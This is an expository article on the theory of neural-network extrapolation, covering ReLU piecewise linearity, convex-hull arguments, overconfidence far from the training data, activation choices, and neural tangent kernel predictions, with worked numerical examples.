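# How trained neural networks behave outside their training data: what can be proved

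## What has to be predicted, and in what sense an input is outside the data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, people gather examples of inputs paired with the outputs they want, and adjust the weights until the function reproduces the pairs. The trained function returns an output for any input of the right format, even one quite unlike the examples. Its outputs for such inputs are its extrapolation. Engineers were having trouble with extrapolation by 1990, and mathematicians have since proved a fair number of theorems about it.

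The task is to predict what a trained network will output at a point where the data did not settle the answer, given the network's architecture (the layout of the function before its weights are set), training method and dataset. The prediction is about the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. A forecast of 27 is right if the network outputs 27, even if the true answer is 36.

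### What fitting leaves open

Most of the theory concerns supervised learning. In the usual setup, described in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026), a network predicts a response y from an input x, and a loss function scores each prediction, for instance by its squared distance from y. The goal is a low average loss over the inputs the network will receive in use. That average can't be computed, so training lowers the average loss over the examples instead. The textbook guarantees that connect the two averages typically assume that the inputs received in use come from the same distribution as the examples. Data give no information about regions they don't cover, so any guarantee there needs a further assumption, a point that Engelke and colleagues trace back to Stone in 1977. Dong and Ma, in *First Steps Toward Understanding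 the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, note that without such assumptions even a two-layer network comes with no guarantee.

Most of the theorems concern networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias) to get a total $z$, and outputs $\max(0, z)$, which is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. A layer is a set of units that share the same inputs, and its width is the number of units in it. Each unit's output is linear in its inputs on either side of a single kink at $z = 0$, so the whole network is piecewise linear.

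Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network. It starts from random weights, works out how the average loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Weight decay, a common addition, also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. When the training loss reaches zero, the network fits the training data exactly. Papers call this interpolation, but the word also has a geometric meaning, and people confuse the two.

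A dataset of three points is enough to show how much this leaves undecided. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1, with outputs 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLU units fit them perfectly, since $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)=|x|$. Now add a third unit that switches on only past $x=2$:

$$f_c(x) = |x| + c\cdot\max(0,\,x-2).$$

The third unit outputs zero at all three data points, so the fit is exact for every value of $c$. At $x=3$ the output is $3+c$, which can be any number. With $c=0$ the function continues in a straight line. With $c=-1$ it is flat from $x=2$ onwards. With $c=6$ its output at $x=3$ is 9, the same as that of $x^2$, which also fits the three points exactly. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, makes the same observation about image classifiers, whose training loss has infinitely many minimisers, only a small subset of which generalise well.

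The value of $c$ therefore depends on the training method. Because the third unit is off at every data point, small changes to its weights do not change the loss. Plain gradient descent therefore never updates that unit, and $c$ keeps its random starting value. Weight decay shrinks $c$ towards zero, which also reduces the norm of the function. The norm here means the smallest sum of squared weights, excluding biases, among all networks of the given type that compute the function. For $f_c$ the norm is $4+2|c|$. The $|x|$ part contributes 4, and a unit with input weight $w$ and output weight $a$ produces a slope of size $|wa|$ and adds $w^2+a^2$ to the sum, which is at least $2|wa|$. The fit with the smallest norm is therefore $c=0$. With the same data and architecture, the output at 3 is close to 3 if weight decay is used and otherwise depends on the random starting weights.

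### Extrapolation error

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, give the definition that most later work can be measured against. Let $g$ be the true function, $f$ the trained network, and $\mathcal{D}$ the training support, meaning the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. Pick a distribution $\mathcal{P}$ over inputs outside $\mathcal{D}$ and a loss $\ell$. The extrapolation error is the average loss over those inputs:

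$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\ell(f(x),g(x))\big].$$

The error depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{P}$, so an error figure is nearly meaningless unless $\mathcal{P}$ is stated. If the true function is $x^2$ and the network computes $|x|$, the squared error is 36 when $\mathcal{P}$ puts all its weight on $x=3$, and 8,100 when it puts all its weight on $x=10$.

The formula also contains $g$, so bounding the error requires an assumption about the target as well as knowledge of the network. Many existing bounds add a penalty for the distance between the two distributions to the error on familiar inputs. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) point out that these bounds quickly become useless, because stretching a unit cube in $d$ dimensions to side $1+\delta$ makes the penalty grow like $\delta\sqrt{d}$. They assume instead that the target is holomorphic,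 a very strong form of smoothness, and prove that polynomials and certain tanh networks fitted on one box approach the target on a larger box as the sample grows. The size of the larger box depends on how smooth the target is.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) claims that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it computes something structurally equivalent to the mechanism behind the data. This is plausible for exact answers at any distance from the data. But Adcock and colleagues have proved it false for useful accuracy a limited distance out, at least for smooth targets and for the best fit within a specially constructed class of models. Gradient descent may or may not find that fit.

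### Four ways to be outside

The simplest way for an input to fall outside the training data is to be larger in magnitude than any training input. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units (2018)* trained small networks on a very easy task, returning the number they receive, using numbers from −5 to 5, and then tested them on numbers from −20 to 20. Networks with sigmoid or tanh units, whose outputs flatten out for large inputs, failed consistently, and using a more nearly linear unit reduced the error only somewhat.

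Kramer and Leonard reported anomalous behaviour of this sort in networks for fault diagnosis in 1990. Barnard and Wessels, in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers* (1992), replied that the cause was a mismatch between the application and the technique, since some applications need only interpolation and others also need extrapolation. Xu and colleagues cite that paper and one by Haley and Soloway (1992) for the finding that feedforward networks extrapolate badly when they learn simple polynomials, although the abstract of Barnard and Wessels is about diagnosis and mentions no polynomials. Browne added in 2002 that how the input is encoded affects extrapolation, according to *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022).

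Rocha and colleagues reproduced the polynomial failure with three networks of 64 hidden units each, which they fitted to $x^2$ on the interval from −3 to 3 and evaluated from −6 to 6. All three matched the curve almost exactly inside the interval and diverged from it immediately outside. A ReLU network whose slope matches the curve's at $x=3$ continues along roughly $6x-9$, so at $x=6$ it returns about 27 instead of 36. The sigmoid network bent towards plateaus near 20 and 23. The third network, which used the smooth GELU units common in language models, stayed closest to the curve over the tested range, but it also grows only linearly further out.

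AI weather models do not always fail on record-breaking events. Engelke and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models generalised to such events less well than physical models. But Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that AI models that forecast probabilities beat the leading physics-based ensemble on heat extremes, including records, in every region and at every lead time they considered. They attribute many of the earlier results to comparisons of single-valued forecasts that aim at different quantities. It may also matter that a record concerns one output at one place, while the atmospheric state given to the model may be much less unusual.

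An input can lie outside the training data without being far from it. The convex hull of a dataset is the smallest region without dents that contains all of it, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Yousefzadeh found that every test image in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) was outside the hull of the training images, but not far outside. In CIFAR-10, the most remote test image was about 3,500 from the hull in pixel distance, while the average pair of training images was 4,838 apart and the hull was 13,621 across.

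New combinations of familiar features are harder to spot. Suppose a medical dataset contains young patients on high doses and old patients on low doses, and the next patient is old and on a high dose. A check that each number lies within its usual range will pass this patient, although the dataset contains no similar patient. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Dong and Ma study the general case, where each feature separately keeps roughly its old distribution but the joint distribution changes, possibly by a lot. They prove that additive models can extrapolate in this setting if the features are not too strongly correlated. An additive model is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature or one group of features.

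In a semantic shift, the correct output changes, but the input may not change at all. Suppose a network reads speed-limit signs in a country that has just switched from miles to kilometres. A photograph of a sign with "50" on it is as deep inside the training support as before, and the network's output is easy to predict because it is the same as last year, but that output is now wrong. This kind of shift can't be detected from the input's position relative to the training data. That matters for claims about the goals of trained agents, which often involve this kind of novelty.

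### The convex-hull argument

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation geometrically, as prediction on an input inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation as prediction on an input outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) had already defined the words this way. Balestriero and colleagues argue that when data has more than about a hundred dimensions, practically every new input falls outside the hull.

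The reason is that a point is outside the hull if it goes further than every training point in any one direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions. Volume also collects near the surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. For points spread evenly over a ball, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi showing that the chance of a new point landing in the hull goes to zero as $d$ grows, so long as the number of training points stays below $2^{d/2}/d$. At $d=100$ that threshold is about 11 trillion. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data, which can be high even if the data follow a thin curve. Learned features don't help much. When Balestriero and colleagues randomly chose 30 of the 512 internal features of a trained image network, 14% of MNIST test images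 lay inside the hull, 1% of ImageNet's, and none of CIFAR-10's.

Image classifiers do well on test sets that lie almost entirely outside the convex hull of their training data. Being outside the hull therefore cannot be what makes them fail, and hull membership is nearly useless for predicting failure.

The test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so they are inside the training support and require no extrapolation in the sense of Xu and colleagues. It therefore does not follow that networks cope with inputs unlike their training data, although the paper's title suggests they do. The two definitions can also disagree the other way round. If a training distribution produces only the values −1, 0 and 1, then 0.5 is inside the hull but outside the support.

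Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the argument uses the wrong coordinates. The last hidden layer of the networks in that study had 128 units, but a second network could compress their activity to eight numbers, sometimes four, with almost no loss of accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull. This result is less decisive than it looks, because tens of thousands of images compressed to four numbers each will surround nearly any point. Balestriero and colleagues had shown a similar effect with the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of all the others. They reduced the corners to fewer dimensions with eight popular methods, and every method made the corners look surrounded.

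A second result in the same study seems more reliable. When each image was represented by 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could directly compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image as predictors of correct classification. Distance was generally the better predictor. The evidence covers only small networks on two image collections, but it agrees with an old definition in the neural-network FAQ that Warren Sarle maintained, where interpolation applies to cases "more or less surrounded by nearby training cases". The hull definition omits the requirement that the training cases be nearby.

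### The order of questions

Different theorems cover different ways an input can be outside the data, so anyone making a forecast first needs to know which way applies. For example, results about inputs that grow along a ray (the half-line $tv$, with $v$ a fixed direction and $t$ increasing from zero) don't help predict the output for the old patient on the high dose.

The next factor is the architecture, which narrows the possible shapes of the network's output far from the data. ReLU networks end in straight lines, and networks with saturating units level off. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a fixed mean and variance for each input, can remove much of the effect of the input's size. The prediction also depends on the training regime. If the network is very wide and its internal features barely change during training (the kernel regime), there are formulas for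 its output. If the features change substantially (feature learning), those formulas no longer apply, and it matters a good deal whether weight decay was used.

The last question is whether the chosen theorem's conditions hold for the given network, and forecasts often go wrong here. The three-point network, for example, is a ReLU network with finitely many kinks, so its graph is eventually a straight line, but only after its last kink at $x=2$. The data end at $x=1$, so this kink cannot be detected from them. A forecast that assumes the network is straight from $x=1$ onward is therefore off by exactly $c$ at $x=3$, unless weight decay has removed the kink.

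## Reading the far-away shape from the architecture alone

Like the three-point network, every ReLU network has no kinks beyond some point and continues in a straight line, whatever its weights and however many inputs and layers it has. We can therefore make this part of a forecast before training starts.

### Why every ray ends in a straight line

On each input, every ReLU unit is either on (its total is positive) or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network with $n$ units has at most $2^n$ on/off patterns. Within a pattern, each unit's state puts one linear inequality on the input, so the inputs that share the pattern form a region with flat sides. The region is convex, meaning the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

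A ray going outwards visits each region at most once, because the regions are convex. If the ray left a region and came back, part of the segment between the two visits would lie outside the region, which convexity rules out. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one for good, and from there on the output is a straight line in $t$. This proof is from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). It also covers convolutional and residual layers, pooling, and leaky ReLU units, which keep a small slope when they are off. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves the same result by induction over the layers.

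The argument depends on what counts as a region, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) compares six ways of counting them. The function $\max(0,\min(x_1,x_2))$ is zero on an L-shaped set, and if that whole set counts as one region, a straight line can leave the region and return to it. If regions are instead defined by which ReLUs are on or off, a line that leaves a region cannot return to it.

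The limit of $2^n$ greatly overestimates how often a network bends along a line. Hanin and Rolnick found that the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units, according to *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020). *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same growth for untrained networks.

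Three units are enough to work through by hand. Let the inputs be $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2+1),\quad h_3=\max(0,\,6-x_1),$$

with output $f=2h_1-h_2+h_3$. In the direction $(1,0)$ the input is $(t,0)$ and the three totals are $t-2$, $t+1$ and $6-t$. So $h_1$ switches on at $t=2$, $h_2$ is on throughout, and $h_3$ switches off at $t=6$:

$$f=\begin{cases}5-2t & t\le 2\\ 1 & 2\le t\le 6\\ t-5 & t\ge 6.\end{cases}$$

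The last bend is at $t=6$. Someone who had seen the output only between $t=2$ and $t=6$ would predict a constant and be wrong by 14 at $t=20$. In the direction $(0,1)$, the last bend is at $t=2$, and from there the output is $2t+2$.

In a network with one hidden layer, a unit with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ computes the sum $t(w\cdot v)+b$ along the ray, so it switches at $t=-b/(w\cdot v)$ if this is positive. The last bend is at the largest such $t$, provided that units switching at the same point do not cancel. Late bends come from units with large biases or with weights almost perpendicular to the ray. In deeper networks a unit can switch several times, so finding the last bend requires following the ray from bend to bend.

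The final slope is easier to get, because at any depth it equals the network's output at $v$ with every bias set to zero. The output at $tv$ is $t$ times what the network would output at $v$ if every bias were divided by $t$, and these divided biases approach zero as $t$ grows. In the example, the network without biases returns $2-1+0=1$ at $(1,0)$ and 2 at $(0,1)$, which match the slopes above.

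### Confidence far from the data

A classifier usually has one output, or score, per class. The softmax function turns the scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ into confidences that sum to 1, with $e^{f_k}/\sum_r e^{f_r}$ as the confidence in class $k$. On the last stretch of a ray, every score of a ReLU classifier is a straight line in $t$, so the score with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin. For example, if there are two classes whose scores have equal intercepts and slopes of 0.5 and 0.2, the gap between the scores is $0.3t$. The confidence in the leading class is then $1/(1+e^{-0.3t})$, which is 0.574 at $t=1$, 0.953 at $t=10$ and 0.9999 at $t=30$.

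Hein and colleagues prove that confidence tends to 1 as the input moves away in almost every direction. They assume that no two classes put identical weights on the input within any region. Two scores can then tie for the steepest slope only in a negligible set of directions. They consider this assumption very weak, and a violation removes the guarantee only in the region where it occurs. The obvious violation is a region where every unit in some layer is off, which makes all the scores constant. This is easy to arrange in a tiny network but presumably rare in a wide one.

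Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides every score by a constant $T$, only makes high confidence appear farther from the data. With $T=10$, the two scores above give a confidence of 0.953 at $t=100$ instead of $t=10$. Abstaining when confidence is low doesn't help either, because the classifier's confidence is high far from the data. However, Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, which adds up bumps centred on the training points, approaches equal confidence in all classes far from the data.

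Pixel values have a fixed range, so a valid image can't be scaled up indefinitely, but the effect appeared quite close to that range. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident of some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

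Their remedy is to train on noise. In the simpler version, half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalises any confident prediction on them. The stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the variant that gets the highest confidence, and penalises that one. On noise altered in this way, average confidence was 100% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 98.5% with the simpler version and 11.2% with ACET, close to the minimum of 10% for ten classes. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not suffer. But the ACET network still had an average confidence of 76% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs of different subjects.

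An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies to it. ACET training raised the scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to $3\times10^{15}$ on MNIST, but on CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9. Eliminating the effect requires a different architecture or a different way of calculating confidence, such as a Bayesian one.

### Units that level off or repeat

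The tanh function rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Along a ray, the weighted sum entering each first-layer tanh unit either grows without limit in magnitude, so the unit's output approaches 1 or −1, or stays constant because the unit's weights are at right angles to the ray. In both cases the unit's output approaches a constant, so the network's output does too. Ziyin and colleagues prove this for any depth, and the constant depends on the ray's direction. A tanh classifier's confidence therefore approaches a value below 1, though that value may be very high, such as 0.999.

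For networks with one input, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the approach to the constant is exponentially fast. Their informal version of the theorem has the network converging at the border of the training domain, which is more than they prove. The formal result concerns inputs going to infinity, at a rate that depends on the weights. A unit that computes $\tanh(0.01t)$ is practically linear up to $t=10$ and has reached only 0.76 at $t=100$. If the data end at 5, such a network can look like a ReLU network over the whole range that anyone tests. (The reverse also happens, since layer normalisation can make a ReLU network level off.)

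Periodic units keep oscillating however far the input moves from the training data. Ziyin and colleagues propose the Snake unit, $x+\frac{1}{a}\sin^2(ax)$, which adds a ripple to a straight line. With one hidden layer of these units, the output is also a straight line plus ripples that never die out, and the line has the same slope on both sides. They prefer Snake to a plain sine because sines are hard to train. Shifting a sine unit's input by $2\pi$ doesn't change its output, so the loss has infinitely many local minima, and gradient descent can get stuck in one because it uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights.

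They also prove that a wide enough Snake network can match any continuous periodic function as closely as one likes, over the entire line. Suitable weights therefore exist, but gradient descent may not find them. It did in one of their experiments, where a Snake network with $a=10$ continued a sine wave at the right frequency. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, followed the same set-up on a wider set of periodic signals and found that Snake networks consistently failed to extrapolate them. Training often raised the frequency, so that the nearly straight part of the unit joined the training points. Even when they trained a single Snake unit to reproduce a Snake function with $a=1$, starting from values of $a$ between 0.7 and 1.3, most runs got stuck in a nearby local minimum and only a small fraction found the right frequency.

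### GELU networks usually diverge on both sides

A GELU unit computes $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. It is very close to ReLU away from zero, differing by only 0.004 at $x=\pm3$. Ziyin and colleagues note that their proof also holds for any continuous unit that approaches ReLU in both directions, so a GELU network also approaches a straight line along every ray.

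A GELU network can diverge on both sides, even though each unit rises on one side and is flat on the other, because units with negative input weights rise to the left instead of the right. Rocha and colleagues fitted a network with 64 GELU units to $x^2$ and found that 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The network's final slopes were +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At $x=200$ and $x=-200$ it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the true value is 40,000.

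The simplest case is a pair of units with opposite input weights:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)+\mathrm{GELU}(-x)=x\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(x/\sqrt{2}\right).$$

The error function erf tends to 1 on the right and −1 on the left, so the sum grows like $|x|$ on both sides. ReLU units are also flat on one side, and two of them make $|x|$ in the same way. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 networks of different widths, and 14 diverged on both sides. The other ended up with only positive input weights, so it levelled off on the left. All 15 were fitting a symmetric target, which more or less requires input weights of both signs, so the proportion that diverge on both sides may well be lower for other targets.

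A GELU network need not diverge in either direction. In *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations*, Yakovlev and Puchkin (2025) subtract one GELU unit from a shifted copy of itself, so their slopes cancel for large positive inputs. The difference follows the input closely over a chosen interval and is flat on both sides of it.

### What the architecture leaves open

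For ReLU and GELU networks, the architecture therefore guarantees that the far-away shape is a line, but doesn't determine the line's slope or where it starts. The slope can be zero even for a network that fits the data perfectly. For any finite set of points with one input, Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation*, construct a ReLU network that joins neighbouring points with straight segments and is constant beyond the outermost ones. On the three-point dataset, this network returns 1 at $x=3$, where $|x|$ is 3.

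Hong and Kratsios also give an extrapolation rate. If the target changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then some ReLU network's error at distance $r$ from the unit cube is at most about $Lr$ plus a term that shrinks as the network grows. This is a weak guarantee of extrapolation, because a network can meet the bound by repeating, at each point outside the cube, its output at the nearest point of the cube. (Their formal corollary also caps the $Lr$ term at large distances, which can't be right for a target that keeps growing, such as $f(x)=x$.) This, too, is an existence result, so citing it as a prediction about a trained network requires a further argument that training leads to that network.

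Some of what we know about how training affects the bends comes from experiments. Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with 12 ReLU units, using 5, 10, 25 and then 150 evenly spaced points. The number of bends with a noticeable effect on the trained network's output hardly changed (10, 10, 11 and 12), while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data mostly moved existing bends to better places.

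The best straight piece for $x^2$ between $3-h$ and 3 has slope $6-h$, so beyond 3 the network should continue slightly less steeply than the curve's tangent at that point. With twelve equal pieces, $h$ is 0.5 and the slope is 5.5, which gives about 25.5 at $x=6$, compared with 27 for the tangent. The slope of 5.5 is only a guess, because trained networks do not place their bends ideally. In a related experiment with 24 training runs, the networks' largest errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times the smallest error possible with the same number of pieces.

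Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for a ReLU network to extrapolate exactly: the target must be piecewise linear, and all its bends must lie inside the training data. A network trained on $|x|$ around zero continues it almost perfectly, while one trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth does not produce the other 47. The conditions are necessary for exactness at any distance, but not sufficient. The three-point network from the previous section meets both when the target is $|x|$, but is still wrong by $c$ at $x=3$ if its third unit keeps a random starting weight. Whether a trained network has such units beyond its data, and how quickly it becomes linear there, depends on how gradient descent moved the weights.

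## Calculating what an infinitely wide network predicts

For a network with infinitely many units in each layer, we can calculate the function that gradient descent would produce without running it. Wide finite networks come close to this infinite case. The calculation needs only the architecture and the training data, and it applies to any input, however far from the training data. It starts from the function that the network computes before training.

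### Random weights give a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units and no biases,

$$f(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x),$$

and draw every weight independently from a standard normal distribution. At a given input, each unit adds an independent random amount with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, the sum becomes normally distributed as $m$ grows, and the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly normal. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Its mean, which is zero here, and its covariance function, or kernel, determine it completely. For this network the kernel is

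$$K(x,x')=2\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(0,w\cdot x)\max(0,w\cdot x')\big]=|x||x'|\,k_1(u),$$

where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs and $k_1(u)=\big(u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\big)/\pi$.

Radford Neal found this limit in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer. Williams worked out the kernel for two other kinds of unit in 1997, and Cho and Saul published the ReLU formula in 2009. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the limit to deep networks by repeating the argument layer by layer. For any two inputs, the covariance in each layer depends only on the two variances and the covariance in the layer below, so a short recursion gives the kernel at any depth.

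Now suppose that we keep only the random functions that pass through the training labels. Write $X$ for the training inputs, $y$ for their labels, $K(x,X)$ for the row of kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $K$ for the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs. The remaining functions form another Gaussian process, with

$$\text{mean } K(x,X)K^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance } K(x,x)-K(x,X)K^{-1}K(X,x).$$

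The mean of the Bayesian posterior for an infinitely wide network is a kernel regression, meaning a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. Lee and colleagues found that this regression's accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was competitive with that of trained networks, and that the networks' accuracy came closer to it as they got wider. The comparison used ordinary test images, so it involved no extrapolation.

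### Gradient descent uses a different kernel

Most people train networks by gradient descent and not by Bayesian conditioning, and the result is different. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what gradient descent does at infinite width. Let $\nabla f(x)$ be the list of derivatives of the output at $x$ with respect to every weight. One small step on the squared loss changes the weights by $-\eta\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\nabla f(x_i)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The output at some other input $x$ then changes by approximately

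$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much changing the weights to correct the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$.

In an ordinary network the derivatives change as the weights change, so $\Theta$ changes too. In a very wide network so many weights contribute to the output that each one barely changes during training. Jacot and colleagues prove that at infinite width $\Theta$ starts at the same value for every random draw of the weights and keeps that value throughout training. Their proof that $\Theta$ stays constant during training assumes smooth units, which rules out ReLU, although they think the assumption is unnecessary.

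*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with a small enough learning rate, a network of width $n$ stays within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of a model that is linear in its weights (though not in its inputs). The theorem covers only inputs of length at most 1, which limits its use for extrapolation. For ReLU networks without biases, the bound can be extended to longer inputs, because multiplying the input by $t > 0$ multiplies the outputs of both the network and the linear model by $t$. The gap between them is also multiplied by $t$, so at a fixed width the absolute error grows as the input is scaled up, while the relative error stays the same.

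Once $\Theta$ is constant, the end of training is easy to find. Every step adds some multiple of each $\Theta(x,x_i)$ to the starting function $f_0$, so the trained function must be $f_0(x)+\sum_i\alpha_i\Theta(x,x_i)$. Choosing the $\alpha_i$ so that this fits the labels gives

$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}y+\Big[f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}f_0(X)\Big],$$

where $\Theta^{-1}$ is the inverse of the kernel matrix on the training inputs.

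The first term is kernel regression on the labels and is the same for every random start. The bracket is left over from the initial function, and is zero at the training inputs but usually not elsewhere. Its average over random starts is zero, because $f_0$ has mean zero at every input and the bracket is linear in $f_0$. Averaging the outputs of many networks therefore removes the bracket, but it remains in the output of a single network. We can also remove it before training by adding a copy of each hidden unit with the same input weights and the opposite output weight. This makes the initial output zero everywhere and does not change the mean prediction.

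If training stops early, the same formula applies with partly fitted labels in place of $y$. Some patterns in the labels take much longer to fit than others. For a batch of 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the fastest pattern, which was almost constant across the digits, had a rate of 0.0457, and the next fastest 0.00108. A network whose training stops early may therefore have learned little more than the average label.

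Experiments agree well with the formula, but they mostly tested inputs close to the training data. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units, and the mean and spread of their outputs followed the predicted curves throughout training. They checked inputs on the segment between two training points. Jacot and colleagues trained networks on four points of a circle and found that the distribution of outputs around the circle was close to the predicted one, even at width 50. Their test included inputs in directions away from the training points, but none farther from the origin.

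Infinite width does not guarantee a constant kernel. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that infinitely wide networks learn features if the output layer is divided by the width instead of its square root. In that case, the formula above no longer holds.

### The two-layer ReLU kernel

For the bias-free network at the start of this section, the NTK has a closed form. The derivatives with respect to the output weights $a_j$ contribute $|x||x'|k_1(u)$, the same as the Gaussian process kernel. The derivative with respect to an input weight vector $w_j$ is proportional to $x$ if the unit is on and zero if it is off. These weights therefore contribute $x\cdot x'$ times twice the fraction of units that are on at both inputs. For random weights that fraction is $(\pi-\arccos u)/2\pi$, so

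$$\Theta(x,x')=|x||x'|\,\big(k_1(u)+u\,k_0(u)\big),\qquad k_0(u)=\frac{\pi-\arccos u}{\pi}.$$

For two inputs of length 1, the kernel is 2 if they are the same and $1/\pi\approx0.318$ if they are at right angles. It is 0 if they point in opposite directions, because no unit is then on for both inputs.

Moving an input outwards along a ray changes its length but not its angles, so $\Theta(tv,x_i)=t\,\Theta(v,x_i)$. The mean prediction is a weighted sum of these terms, so it also scales with $t$. It is exactly linear along every ray from the origin, for any training data. (If the network has biases, the prediction only approaches a straight line as $t$ grows.)

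### An example with two training points

Train this network on $(1,0)$ with label 1 and $(0,1)$ with label 0. The kernel matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 0.318 off it, and solving

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0.318\\0.318&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1\\\alpha_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

gives $\alpha_1=0.513$ and $\alpha_2=-0.082$. At $(10,0)$ the kernel values are 20 and 3.18, so the mean prediction is $20\times0.513-3.18\times0.082=10$. At $(-1,0)$ they are 0 and 0.318, and the prediction is $-0.026$.

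The following table compares the trained network with the Bayesian posterior for the same architecture and with a Gaussian process that uses the Gaussian (radial basis function, or RBF) kernel $e^{-|x-x'|^2/2}$. Each entry is a mean plus or minus one standard deviation. For the trained network, this is the standard deviation of the leftover term over random initializations.

| Input | Trained by gradient descent (NTK) | Bayesian posterior, same network | RBF kernel |
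|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.784 ± 0.52 | 0.810 ± 0.52 | 0.443 ± 0.68 |
| (10, 0) | 10 ± 0 | 10 ± 0 | 0 ± 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.026 ± 0.96 | −0.113 ± 0.94 | 0 ± 0.93 |
| (−10, 0) | −0.26 ± 9.6 | −1.13 ± 9.4 | 0 ± 1 |

Any ReLU network without biases that returns 1 at $(1,0)$ must return 10 at $(10,0)$, whatever its width or training method. The prediction of 10 can therefore be derived without the kernel theory, and its standard deviation is zero only because the network has no biases.

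The value at $(-1,0)$ does need the theory. No unit that is on at $(1,0)$ is also on at $(-1,0)$, so fitting the label at $(1,0)$ has no direct effect there. But fitting that label also raises the output at $(0,1)$, and gradient descent pushes that output back down to zero. Some of the units involved are also on at $(-1,0)$, so the output there becomes a small negative number. Someone who looked only at the two labels might instead predict $-1$, guessing that the network had learned to return the first coordinate.

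The mean, $-0.026$, would still poorly predict the output of one particular network, because the leftover has a standard deviation of 0.96. Half of the units that are on at $(-1,0)$ are off at both training points, so training never changes their weights. The mean describes an average over many networks, or one network whose initial output was zero.

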